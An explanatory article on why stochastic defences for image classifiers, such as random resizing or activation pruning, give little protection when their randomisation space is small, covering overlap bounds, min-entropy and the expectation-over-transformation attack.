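# Why small randomisation spaces fail to protect classifiers

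## What a stochastic defence is and why it was expected to work

A stochastic defence is meant to protect a machine-learning classifier from manipulated inputs by making fresh random choices each time the classifier runs. For example, an image classifier might rotate each picture by a random angle before labelling it. An attacker who alters a picture to cause an error then cannot know which rotation the classifier will apply. Researchers have proposed many such defences since 2017, and other researchers have broken many of them. A recurring weakness was that the random choices were too few or too similar to hinder an attacker. Most of the experiments concern image classification.

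### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would produce a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded for every network and image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. Random noise was much less effective. The network still classified about half of the handwritten digits correctly when they were so noisy that a person could hardly read them, but it misclassified all the adversarial versions.

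A perturbation made to fool one network often fooled another, even one trained on different data. This is called transfer. In tests on handwritten digits, perturbed images that always fooled their target network fooled other networks between 2% and 87% of the time. Transfer matters for stochastic defences because two random draws act in some ways like two different networks.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to the roughly linear way in which networks add up their inputs. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, an attacker who shifts every input by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the output will raise it by εmn. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has more than 260,000 values, so the small shifts add up to a large change in the output. Theorists still study the effect, for example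 in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace it with a different picture, so researchers set a limit called the perturbation budget, written ε. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) describe the common choice for images, which limits the change to each pixel value. The usual limit is 8/255, which means that on a scale from 0 to 255, the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers need not obey this limit, but they argue that a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

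Some attackers want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) and others want a particular one (a targeted attack). The attack success rate is the share of inputs that meet the attacker's aim after the attack, counting only inputs that did not meet it before. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its trained weights, and the design of any defence. A query-only attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing against the white-box attacker, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a defender should never rely on keeping the design secret. Some early tests of stochastic defences used a weaker attacker, who knew the model but did not know that a defence was in place.

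### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the main yardstick. It changes the image in small steps, each of the form

xᵢ₊₁ = Π[ xᵢ + α · sgn( ∇ₓ L(f(xᵢ), y) ) ]

Here xᵢ is the image after i steps, f(xᵢ) is the classifier's output for it, and y is the correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same step size α. The projection Π moves any value that is further than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired label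 and steps to decrease the loss instead of increasing it.

PGD-k takes k such steps. With a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a pixel value reaches the limit after four steps in the same direction. The older method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε.

Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD is close to the best possible gradient-based attack. For each of several images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points within the perturbation budget, and the final losses were close together with no outliers. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not find perturbations with much higher loss.

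### Random choices and where they enter

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues write a defended classifier as f(t_θ(x)) in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022). The defence draws a random value θ, applies the transformation t_θ to the input x, and passes the result to the ordinary classifier f. In their simplest example, t_θ rotates the image by an angle θ drawn uniformly from −90 to 90 degrees, a defence that plain PGD defeated. Each random choice is called a draw, and the randomisation space Θ is the set of all possible choices together with their probabilities. A white-box attacker knows Θ but not the draw that the defence will make. *Output Randomization* (2021) likewise assumes that attackers know the type of randomness but not the values drawn.

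The definition includes probabilities because the number of possible outcomes alone can mislead. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) resized each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then placed it at random in a 331-pixel frame padded with zeros. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. A 330-pixel image fits in only 4 positions, while a 299-pixel image fits in 1,089. If the defence picks a size uniformly at random and then a position uniformly at random, each combination at the largest size comes up about once in 128 draws, and each one at the smallest size about once in 35,000.

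Most stochastic defences act on the input in this way. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried random crops. They also tried discarding a random half of the pixels and rebuilding the picture from the rest, and "quilting", which assembles a new picture from small patches of clean images. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) went furthest and randomly combined many individually weak transformations, 25 of them by Gao and colleagues' count.

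Randomness can also act inside the network, on the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) draws activations from each layer r times, with replacement. Each draw picks activation j with probability pⱼ, its absolute value divided by the sum of the absolute values in the layer. Activations that are never picked become zero. The method divides each remaining activation by its probability of being kept, 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ, so that every activation stays the same on average. The random choice θ is the pattern of kept activations, and the input is unchanged.

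A defender can instead randomise the model. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2018) describes one proposal that adds random noise to a trained network's weights and another that keeps a pool of trained networks and picks one for each input. With a pool, the randomisation space is only as large as the number of networks the defender has trained. Some defences alter the output, which hampers attackers who rely on the model's answers. According to *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), random changes to the input can reduce accuracy on ordinary images, whereas changing only the output scores can leave the predicted label unchanged.

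A stochastic defence draws fresh random numbers for each query, so the term excludes defences that rely only on a fixed secret. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), for example, a secret key determines how the defence scrambles each image. The algorithm is public, the key stays the same between queries, and a defender who wants a new key has to retrain the model. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can replace it easily and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers meet these conditions, but a single random vector that the defender always adds to the output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) combines fixed keys with fresh draws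 by choosing at random among four models, each with its own key. Accuracy under attack stayed high when the attacker knew one of the four keys, whereas a model with a single key loses most of its protection once that key leaks.

### One draw or a vote

A defended classifier can return a label after one random draw or after several. In a majority vote, it makes n independent draws, classifies the input under each, and returns the most common label. The more the labels vary from draw to draw, the more votes the classifier needs for a stable result, so n has tended to grow with the randomisation space. The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* gives n as 1 for most defences with a small space, about 30 for random cropping, and 500 or more for the largest spaces.

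These figures are conventions and not always strict votes. Guo and colleagues averaged the model's predictions over 30 crops. Xie and colleagues normally used one draw but averaged over 30 for a competition entry. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote over their labels, which allows a mathematical guarantee within a certain distance of the input. Gao and colleagues list this method among the defences with 500 votes or more, but *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gives the original setting as 100.

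Voting makes the classifier more useful and more predictable. *Stochastic Security* (2020) describes the limiting case, in which the classifier averages its output over all possible draws and the result is a deterministic function of the input, even though each pass is random.

### The case for randomness

The most direct argument, from Xie and colleagues, is that perturbations from many-step attacks transfer poorly because they are fitted closely to one particular network. Resizing and shifting the image at random moves the perturbation relative to the network's filters. The attacker then faces a different version of the classifier from the one they optimised against, and the perturbation may no longer work.

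Their experiments seemed to support this. The Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong iterative method, reduced an undefended Inception-v3 network's accuracy from 100% to 0% on images it had classified correctly. When the same altered images were randomly resized and padded, accuracy was 96.9%. It was 97.4% when the attacker knew about the defence but optimised against one fixed pattern. The defence reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly, to between 97.3% and 99.3% across four networks. Combined with adversarial training (training the network on adversarial examples), it came second among 107 entries in a 2017 competition.

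Even a tiny randomisation space appeared to help. Xie and colleagues tested just four padding patterns, with the attacker optimising against three and the classifier using the fourth. Inception-v3 still classified 70.2% of the images correctly under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which had reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0%.

They accepted that the strongest attacker would optimise against all 12,528 patterns at once, but dismissed this as "computationally impossible". One of their own results suggested that an attacker might not need to. Optimising against just 21 patterns reduced Inception-v3's accuracy to 62.9% on a sample of 500 images, so a perturbation that works on a few well-chosen patterns evidently works on many others.

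The other main argument is that randomness disrupts PGD, which depends on its steps adding up. A stochastic defence makes a new draw for each step's gradient. If the gradient pushes a pixel value up under one angle and down under the next, the two steps cancel. An attacker can average the gradient over many draws before each step. Dhillon and colleagues did this when they tested their own defence, but they found that it took much more computation and was noisier than attacking a fixed network. Sharad and colleagues later defeated three randomised defences with attacks of this sort, though they also found that more randomness forced the attacker to use more steps or larger perturbations.

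Dhillon and colleagues also appealed to game theory, treating attacker and defender as players in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The best strategy in such games is generally random, just as a player of rock, paper, scissors does badly by always choosing rock. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) strengthened this argument by proving that the game between attacker and classifier always has approximate equilibria when both sides may randomise. The argument supports randomising over a well-chosen mixture of classifiers, but it gives no reason to think that random rotation or random pruning of activations is close to the best mixture.

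The evidence for stochastic defences is stronger when attackers can only query the model. These attackers estimate how to change an image by comparing the model's answers to similar inputs, and random variation in the answers makes the comparison less reliable. Gao and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of these defences, agree in their summary *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* that randomness makes these attacks harder, especially for an attacker with few queries. They found no evidence that random pre-processing works against white-box attackers.

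Both main arguments assume that the draws differ in ways that hinder the attack. If a perturbation that fools the classifier at 10 degrees also fools it at most other angles, the attacker does not need to predict the angle. If the gradients under different draws mostly agree in sign, the steps of PGD still add up. A stochastic defence therefore needs enough choices, and choices different enough from one another, that a perturbation fitted to some of them stops working on the rest.

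## How the number of random choices limits the protection

A white-box attacker must choose one perturbation before the defence makes its random draw. The attack's success rate is the probability that the defence draws a configuration this perturbation fools. The number of possible draws sets a minimum for that rate, and how far the attacker can exceed it depends on how much the draws have in common.

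### Overlapping sets of perturbations

For a given input and its correct label, let Sᵢ be the set of perturbations within the budget that make the classifier give a wrong label under random draw i. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, define these sets for a randomised ensemble, a defence that picks one of M trained classifiers at random for each input. They make no assumptions about how the classifiers work, and their results carry over to any defence with a finite randomisation space, because a single classifier whose input is rotated in one of M possible ways is equivalent to M different classifiers.

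Suppose that draw i has probability qᵢ and that the classifier answers after a single draw. A perturbation δ then succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of the qᵢ for all the draws it fools, and the attacker looks for the largest such sum:

success = max over δ of Σᵢ qᵢ · [δ ∈ Sᵢ]

The bracket equals 1 if δ is in Sᵢ and 0 if not. The best perturbation therefore lies in the overlap of the sets whose draws have the greatest total probability. If all M draws are equally likely, each set that contains δ adds 1/M to the success rate, so the rate can only be 0, 1/M, 2/M and so on up to 1. If any set contains a perturbation, the attacker can succeed at least 1/M of the time.

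The sketch below shows the two extremes for M = 3, with the permitted perturbations laid out along a line. A # marks a perturbation that fools the draw, and the bottom row counts how many draws each perturbation fools.

```
Disjoint sets
  draw 1   #####..........
  draw 2   .....#####.....
  draw 3   ..........#####
  fooled   111111111111111     best attack: 1/3

A common point
  draw 1   #########......
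  draw 2   ......#########
  draw 3   ...#########...
  fooled   111222333222111     best attack: 3/3
```

Consider two defences that each pick one of three equally likely draws, where an attacker who knew the draw could always succeed. In the first defence, the sets of inputs that fool the classifier under each draw are disjoint, so an attacker who doesn't know the draw succeeds one time in three. In the second, all three sets share a point, and the attacker can always succeed by using it, so randomising adds no protection.

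The 1/M steps change how one early result should be read. When Xie and colleagues tested four padding patterns, the classifier's 70.2% accuracy was on the one pattern that the attack had not been optimised against. A real defence would have to draw from all four. If the perturbations always fooled the classifier on the other three patterns, then with an even draw the attack would succeed about 82% of the time, since (3 + 0.298)/4 ≈ 0.82.

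When the random choices are not equally likely, the attacker's best perturbation may not be the one that works against the most choices. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) gives an example with four classifiers. One perturbation fools classifiers 1, 2 and 3, another fools 1 and 4, and a third fools 3 and 4, but no perturbation fools any of these groups plus another classifier. If all four classifiers are equally likely, the attacker does best by fooling the group of three, which succeeds 75% of the time. If the defence instead picks classifier 4 with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1, fooling the group of three succeeds only 30% of the time, while fooling either pair succeeds 80% of the time.

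Finding the best overlap can be hard, since there are up to 2ᴹ groups of draws to consider, more than a million for 20 draws. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that, for some budgets, deciding whether any perturbation reaches a given success rate is NP-hard, even with two classes and linear classifiers. No known method is therefore guaranteed to solve every case in a reasonable time as M grows. This gives the defender some hope that an attacker won't find the overlaps in a large space, but only in the worst case. When the draws are similar, an attacker may find a large overlap easily, for instance by averaging gradients over a sample of draws. The hardness result also means that a measured success rate is only a lower limit on the best attack's success rate.

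### When mixing two classifiers helps

The adversarial risk η is the best attack's success rate averaged over all inputs, which equals one minus the true robust accuracy. Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out exactly when choosing randomly between two classifiers gives a lower adversarial risk than using either one alone.

Call a classifier vulnerable at an input if some perturbation within the budget fools it. Every input then falls into one of five groups:

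- neither classifier is vulnerable;
- only classifier 1 is vulnerable;
- only classifier 2 is vulnerable;
- both are vulnerable, and some perturbation fools both at once;
- both are vulnerable, but no perturbation fools both at once.

The last group is R₁, and P(R₁) is the share of inputs in it. The attacker has to guess only on these inputs, because on every other input a single perturbation does as much damage as any perturbation could.

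The theorem states that mixing beats the better of the two classifiers if and only if

P(R₁) > |η₁ − η₂|

where η₁ and η₂ are the two classifiers' own risks. When the condition holds, the best mixture picks each classifier half the time, and its risk is

η = ½ (η₁ + η₂ − P(R₁)).

When it fails, the defender does at least as well by always using the more robust classifier.

The proof is based on how the risk changes as q, the probability of picking classifier 1, goes from 0 to 1. Inputs in R₁ contribute P(R₁) · max(q, 1 − q), because the attacker targets whichever classifier is more likely to be picked. This term falls at a rate of P(R₁) until q reaches ½, then rises at the same rate. Inputs where only one classifier is vulnerable change the total at a constant rate of η₁ − η₂. Inputs with a shared perturbation contribute the same amount for every q. If P(R₁) is larger than |η₁ − η₂|, the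 gap between the classifiers' risks, the total falls until q = ½ and then rises. If P(R₁) is smaller, the total either rises or falls throughout, so it is lowest at q = 0 or q = 1.

For example, if two classifiers have a risk of 0.5 each and P(R₁) = 0.2, an even mixture has a risk of ½ (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2) = 0.4. Out of 100 inputs, there might be 20 in R₁, 30 where one perturbation fools both classifiers and 50 where neither is vulnerable. The attacker always succeeds on the 30 and succeeds half the time on the 20, so the mixture makes 40 errors on average, compared with 50 for either classifier alone. If classifier 2 instead has a risk of 0.75 and P(R₁) is still 0.2, the gap between the two risks is 0.25, which exceeds P(R₁). An even mixture then has a risk of 0.525, slightly worse than classifier 1 alone.

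P(R₁) cannot exceed the smaller of the two risks, so two classifiers that each have a risk of 0.5 can reach a combined risk of 0.25 at best. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that the transfer of adversarial examples between classifiers makes it very difficult in practice to bring P(R₁) close to its maximum. Their theorem also rules out an uneven split of probability between the two classifiers as the single best choice, although Pinot and colleagues (2020) reported a 90%–10% split for a trained ensemble.

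### A lower bound for any number of choices

With more than two classifiers there are too many arrangements to list, but Dbouk and Shanbhag found limits that hold for all of them. Number the classifiers from the most robust to the least, so that η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M. Whatever probabilities the defender chooses, the risk of the mixture satisfies

min over k of (η_k / k) ≤ η ≤ η_M.

The upper limit means that a mixture's risk is never higher than that of its worst classifier, but the lower limit matters more here. For five classifiers with a risk of 0.5 each, the ratios are 0.5, 0.25, 0.167, 0.125 and 0.1, so no mixture of them can have a risk below 0.1.

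If a defence picks at random among five classifiers, and an attacker can fool each of them on half of the inputs, at least one classifier must be picked with a probability of 1/5 or more. An attacker who always targets that classifier causes errors at least 0.5 × 1/5 = 10% of the time.

Unequal risks need a longer proof, in three steps.

1. Assume the best case for the defender, in which no perturbation ever fools two classifiers at once. This leaves each classifier's own risk unchanged and can only lower the risk of the mixture. On each input the attacker now aims at the most probable of the vulnerable classifiers.

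2. Rearrange which classifiers are vulnerable where. Take two equally large groups of inputs, one where the classifiers in a set I are vulnerable and one where those in a set J are. Replace them with one group where everything in I or J is vulnerable and one where only the classifiers in both are. Each classifier is still vulnerable on the same number of inputs. The attacker's total cannot rise, because the larger of the two old maxima is the maximum over the combined set, and the smaller is at least as large as the maximum over the shared set. Repeating this leads to a nested arrangement, in which every input that defeats a robust classifier also defeats all the weaker ones.

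3. Find the best probabilities for the nested arrangement. If the defender divides the probability equally among the k most robust classifiers, at least one of them is vulnerable on a share η_k of the inputs, and the attacker succeeds there with probability 1/k. The risk is η_k/k. For any fixed ordering of the probabilities the risk changes linearly, so its minimum lies at a corner of the allowed region. The corners are equal splits, and the best of them is one over the k most robust classifiers.

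The bound shows when extra classifiers are too weak to help. If three classifiers have risks of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the ratios are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, so no mixture can beat the most robust classifier on its own. A second classifier can help only if its risk is less than twice that of the first. Classifiers that an attacker can always fool are still of some use if there are enough of them. If the first classifier has a risk of 0.3, adding such classifiers cannot help until there are at least four in all, because the bound for M classifiers is the smaller of 0.3 and 1/M.

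If every choice has the same risk η, the defender therefore needs at least η/r choices to bring the risk down to r. White-box attacks fool ordinary networks on nearly every image, so a defence that puts random choices around such a network starts from a risk near 1. With four choices, the attacker still succeeds around 25% of the time or more, and reducing that to 1% takes about a hundred choices with no overlap.

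Dbouk and Shanbhag show that the bound is the best possible by constructing classifiers that each err on a single perturbation, a different one for each classifier. Real classifiers need not behave this way, so the bound does not predict how robust a real ensemble will be. Dbouk and Shanbhag's own trained ensembles remained well short of the bound.

These results compare a random choice with the individual classifiers, but a defender could also run all the classifiers and combine their answers by a fixed rule. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for problems with two classes, some fixed rule is always at least as robust as the random choice. Take M equally likely classifiers that answer 0 or 1, and consider the M rules "answer 1 if at least j of them answer 1", for j from 1 to M. The risk of the random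 choice equals the average risk of these rules, so at least one rule has a risk no higher than that of the random choice. With three disjoint sets, a random choice errs a third of the time under attack, while a majority vote never errs, because the attacker can change only one of the three answers.

The random choice takes less computation because it runs one classifier instead of M. It may also have an advantage when there are more than two classes. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) constructed data distributions on which the best random classifier has a significantly lower risk than the best deterministic one. They also identified three conditions that the structure of the data must meet for this to happen.

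### Count, entropy and effective variety

Draws that are fooled by the same perturbations act as one draw, so a large number of draws does not guarantee protection. Adding a draw can even weaken the defence. Suppose two equally likely draws have disjoint fooling sets at some input, so the best attack succeeds half the time. The defender then adds a third draw with the same fooling set as the second and makes all three equally likely. The attacker can now choose a perturbation that fools both matching draws and succeed two times in three. To bring the success rate back to half, the defender has to give the matching pair a combined probability of ½. For three classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that the best probabilities are always among ten candidates. Three of these assign ½ to one classifier and ¼ to each of the others, which fits this case.

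Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues express the point in a formula that also covers infinite spaces. At each input, add up the probability of all the vulnerable draws, then subtract the probability of the largest group that a single perturbation fools. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player wins by guessing which side of a coin the other has chosen. The risk of a random choice is then

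η = (average risk of the draws) − (average matching penny gap).

With three disjoint sets the gap is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and if the sets share a point it is 0. For two equally likely classifiers the average gap is ½ P(R₁), which gives the earlier theorem. If the gap is zero everywhere, the defender does at least as well with the best single draw as with randomising.

The number of classifiers alone determines little about the protection. In one example, a single classifier assigns a label to some region, and widening that region by different margins produces further classifiers with parallel boundaries. A perturbation that carries an input across the furthest boundary within reach also crosses all the nearer ones, so the gap is zero for any number of classifiers.

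The other example has the largest possible gap. The data consist of one point, and each classifier errs only at or beyond a straight boundary whose straight-line distance from that point is exactly ε. The boundaries face in all directions, so each classifier has exactly one fooling perturbation, pointing straight at its boundary, and no two classifiers share one. Each classifier has a risk of 1 on its own, but if the defence picks a direction at random from all of them, any one perturbation succeeds with probability 0.

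This perfect protection depends on the attacker's budget being exactly ε. In two dimensions, an attacker with a budget 10% larger can fool every classifier whose boundary faces within about 25 degrees of the direction it chooses, which is 14% of an evenly spread set. The defence still has infinitely many classifiers to choose from, but against this attacker it protects only about as well as a random choice among seven classifiers, no two of which can be fooled by the same perturbation.

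We can define the effective variety of a randomisation space at an input as the reciprocal of the best attack's success rate on that input. If the best perturbation succeeds half the time, the effective variety is 2, however many random choices the space contains.

Entropy, the usual measure of randomness, averages −log₂ of the probability over all outcomes, so rare outcomes contribute little. The most likely outcome matters more to an attacker, and *min-entropy* measures how predictable it is. NIST, the US standards institute, describes min-entropy as a worst-case measure of unpredictability and defines it as −log₂ of the largest probability. If every draw is vulnerable at an input, the attacker can always target the most likely one, so the effective variety is at most 2 to the power of the min-entropy. That is at most 2 to the power of the entropy, which is at most the count.

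These numbers can differ greatly, as they do for the resizing and padding defence of Xie and colleagues. The table again assumes that the defence chooses a size uniformly, then a position uniformly. The last row comes from their attack on 21 patterns, which caused errors on 37.1% of the images.

| Measure | Equivalent number of choices |
|---|---|
| Count | 12,528 |
| Entropy (12.7 bits) | about 6,500 equally likely |
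| Min-entropy (7 bits) | 128 equally likely |
| Effective variety, from the measured attack | fewer than 3 without overlap |

The same perturbation can also fool networks with quite different designs. In *MTDeep*, Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) proposed switching at random between several trained networks. They trained three networks of different types to classify handwritten digits, and measured how often a perturbation made for one fooled the others. They made the perturbations with the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. The last column averages the three rates, which gives the attacker's success rate if the defence picks a network uniformly at random.

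| Perturbation made for | Fools convolutional | Fools fully connected | Fools recurrent | Uniform choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 88% | 64% | 64% | 72% |
| Fully connected network | 52% | 98% | 76% | 75% |
| Recurrent network | 25% | 62% | 90% | 59% |

Without any overlap, the attacker could expect a success rate of about 33%. The actual rate of 75% corresponds to an effective variety of about 1.3, even though each perturbation was designed to fool only one network. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the same researchers used universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network when added to almost any image. A pattern made for the network VGG-F fooled it on 94% of images, and also fooled CaffeNet on 74% and GoogLeNet on 46%.

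Sengupta and colleagues proposed a score for this called differential immunity. For each attack, they take the difference between the highest and lowest fooling rates across the networks, add 1, and divide by the highest rate plus 1. The score is the smallest result over all the attacks, and a value near 1 is meant to indicate that each attack works on some networks and not on others. The three networks that classify digits score about 0.29, and the researchers called the immunity of their ensembles weak. The score can also be too generous, because it depends only on the highest and lowest rates for each attack. If every attack fooled 99 out of 100 networks, the score would be close to 1, but a network chosen uniformly at random would still be fooled 99% of the time.

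A designer can calculate the count, the entropy and the min-entropy from the description of the defence alone. The effective variety also depends on the trained classifier, the input and the budget. An attack can set an upper bound on the effective variety, and a stronger attack may lower that bound.

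## Attacking the average over sampled random choices

To defeat a randomised defence reliably, an attacker needs a perturbation that fools the classifier under most of the random draws. The standard white-box method, called expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over a sample of draws before each step. The sample can be small no matter how many random choices the defence has. In 2018, researchers used EOT to reduce the accuracy of several published defences to zero.

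### How the attack works

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed EOT for physical objects, not for attacking defences. Ordinary adversarial examples often stop working when the angle, distance or lighting changes, so they wanted a single pattern that would fool a classifier from any viewpoint. They 3D-printed a turtle with such a pattern, and a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in 2.

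A random viewpoint and a random defensive transformation pose the same problem for the attacker. In both cases the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that makes the average loss as large as possible:

max over δ of E_θ[ L( f(t_θ(x + δ)), y ) ]

Here E_θ is the average over all the draws in Θ, weighted by their probabilities. The gradient of this average equals the average of the gradients under the single draws, so the attacker can estimate it from a sample. Each step of PGD then becomes:

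1. Draw m random choices θ₁, …, θ_m from Θ.
2. Apply each one to the current image xᵢ and compute the gradient of the loss, which gives m gradients.
3. Average them: ĝ = (1/m) Σⱼ ∇ₓ L( f(t_θⱼ(xᵢ)), y ).
4. Take the usual step with the average: xᵢ₊₁ = Π[ xᵢ + α · sgn(ĝ) ].
5. Discard the draws and start again from step 1 with new ones.

EOT-m means EOT with m draws per step, so EOT-1 is plain PGD, which makes one draw per step. An attack with k steps computes k × m gradients, so 100 steps of EOT-30 compute 3,000 gradients.

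Restarting the attack from several random starting points does not replace averaging over the random choices. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined a defence that drops random pixels and fills in the gaps. The defence's designers had tested it using many restarts but ignored the randomness at each step of the attack, an approach the paper describes as typically insufficient. A restart changes where the attack begins but does not make the gradients less noisy.

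### Why a small sample is enough

The computation a step requires and the step's accuracy both depend on m, not on the number of choices in Θ. If the gradient for one pixel value has a standard deviation of σ across draws, the average of m independent draws has a standard error of σ/√m. Similarly, an opinion poll needs about as many respondents in a large country as in a small one.

PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so the estimate can be quite rough. Suppose the gradient for some pixel value varies so much between draws that its true average is only a fifth of σ. If the errors are roughly normal, a single draw gives the wrong sign 42% of the time. Averaging 10 draws reduces this to 26%, 30 draws to 14% and 100 draws to 2%. Fewer draws are needed for pixel values whose gradients vary less relative to their average.

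The attacker also has to know how well a finished perturbation works. Suppose it fools a share p of all draws, and a test on n fresh draws gives a share p̂. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance of a large error:

P( |p̂ − p| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

For an error of at most t = 0.1 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be 0.05 or less, which requires n ≥ ln(40)/0.02, or 185 draws. This number is the same whether Θ holds a thousand choices or 10¹⁰⁰. Reducing the error to at most 0.01 takes about 18,400 draws, again regardless of Θ.

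The inequality holds only if the attacker fixes the perturbation before making the test draws. A perturbation fitted to certain draws may work on nearly all of them but on few others, so testing it on the same draws exaggerates its success.

Attackers typically use between 10 and 30 draws per step, according to *Stochastic Security*. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) used 10, because larger samples brought no significant gain against the defences it tested. The number needed depends on how much the results vary from draw to draw. *Stochastic Security* used 150 draws to get a stable estimate of the average output of its own defence, and argues that an attacker who uses too few may declare success too early.

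An attacker can sample the random choices with little computation and estimate the average gradient accurately, yet still fail if no perturbation within the budget fools the classifier on many draws at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation. For instance, making an adversarial image robust to rotations of up to 30 degrees took a smaller change than making it robust to rotation, shifting and rescaling together. More varied draws can therefore still protect a classifier, but a space cannot protect it merely by being too large to search.

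The average gradient can also differ considerably from the gradient of any particular draw. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) studied defences that use an image generator to clean each input, and found that the EOT gradient had a mean correlation of only 0.17 with the gradient for the draw the defence actually used. The paper concludes that EOT works more like a transfer attack, from the sampled draws to an unseen one, than like an attack with the true gradient. This leaves such a defence some protection, but 0.17 is well above the correlation of about 0.02 that is typical for two random directions in a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, and an attacker who takes many steps can build on a weak common direction.

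### Random resizing and padding

EOT's best-known success was defeating the resizing and padding defence of Xie and colleagues. An image resized to width r can be placed in (331 − r + 1)² positions, which gives 12,528 patterns across all widths from 299 to 330. Xie and colleagues thought that attacking all of them would take extremely long and might not converge.

The first worry is misplaced because the attacker doesn't have to work through every pattern. EOT-30 uses 30 gradients per step instead of 12,528. Even checking one finished image against every pattern is feasible, since it takes 12,528 runs of the classifier, about a quarter of the work of classifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images once. The second worry was more reasonable, because nobody had shown that a single small perturbation could fool so many patterns.

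Xie and colleagues attacked a fixed set of 21 patterns instead. They resized the image to five widths (299, 307, 315, 323 and 331 pixels) and placed each version in the four corners and the centre of the frame. At 331 pixels the image fills the frame, so that width gives only one pattern, and the defence never uses it. If the defence picks a width uniformly and then a position uniformly, it produces one of the other 20 patterns about once in 350 draws.

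The researchers recorded the accuracy of the Inception-v3 network both on the patterns they had attacked and on random ones:

| Attack on 21 fixed patterns | Accuracy on those patterns | Accuracy on random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Single step, budget 2/255 | 37.3% | 41.2% |
| Single step, budget 10/255 | 30.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0.6% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.6% | 62.9% |

The crudest method, a single step of the largest size, reduced accuracy on random patterns the most, to 32.8%. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which both take many steps, fooled the network almost every time on the 21 patterns used to build the attacks but much less often on other patterns, because they had overfitted to those 21.

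The attack can easily overfit because it can adjust more than 260,000 pixel values to satisfy only 21 conditions. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack also search for the smallest change that works, so they tend to stop just past the point where the label changes. Moving the image by a few pixels can then restore the original label. A single large step cannot fit the details of particular patterns, so it transfers well, but it is too imprecise to fool the network on the remaining third of the images.

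Attacking more patterns together reduced overfitting. When the Carlini–Wagner attack targeted a single pattern, accuracy on random patterns was still 97.4%, so attacking more than 21 patterns seemed likely to lower accuracy further.

If the attacker keeps the same m draws throughout, the perturbation gradually adapts to them. Redrawing at every step prevents this, because a detail that helps against one step's sample usually does nothing for the next, and only changes that work across the randomisation space accumulate. Reusing some draws does little harm. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found it slow to render new views of their 3D objects, so they averaged over batches of 40 views and kept up to 32 of them from one step to the next. On 100 new views of each object, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 83.4% of the time on average, although the rate varied widely between objects.

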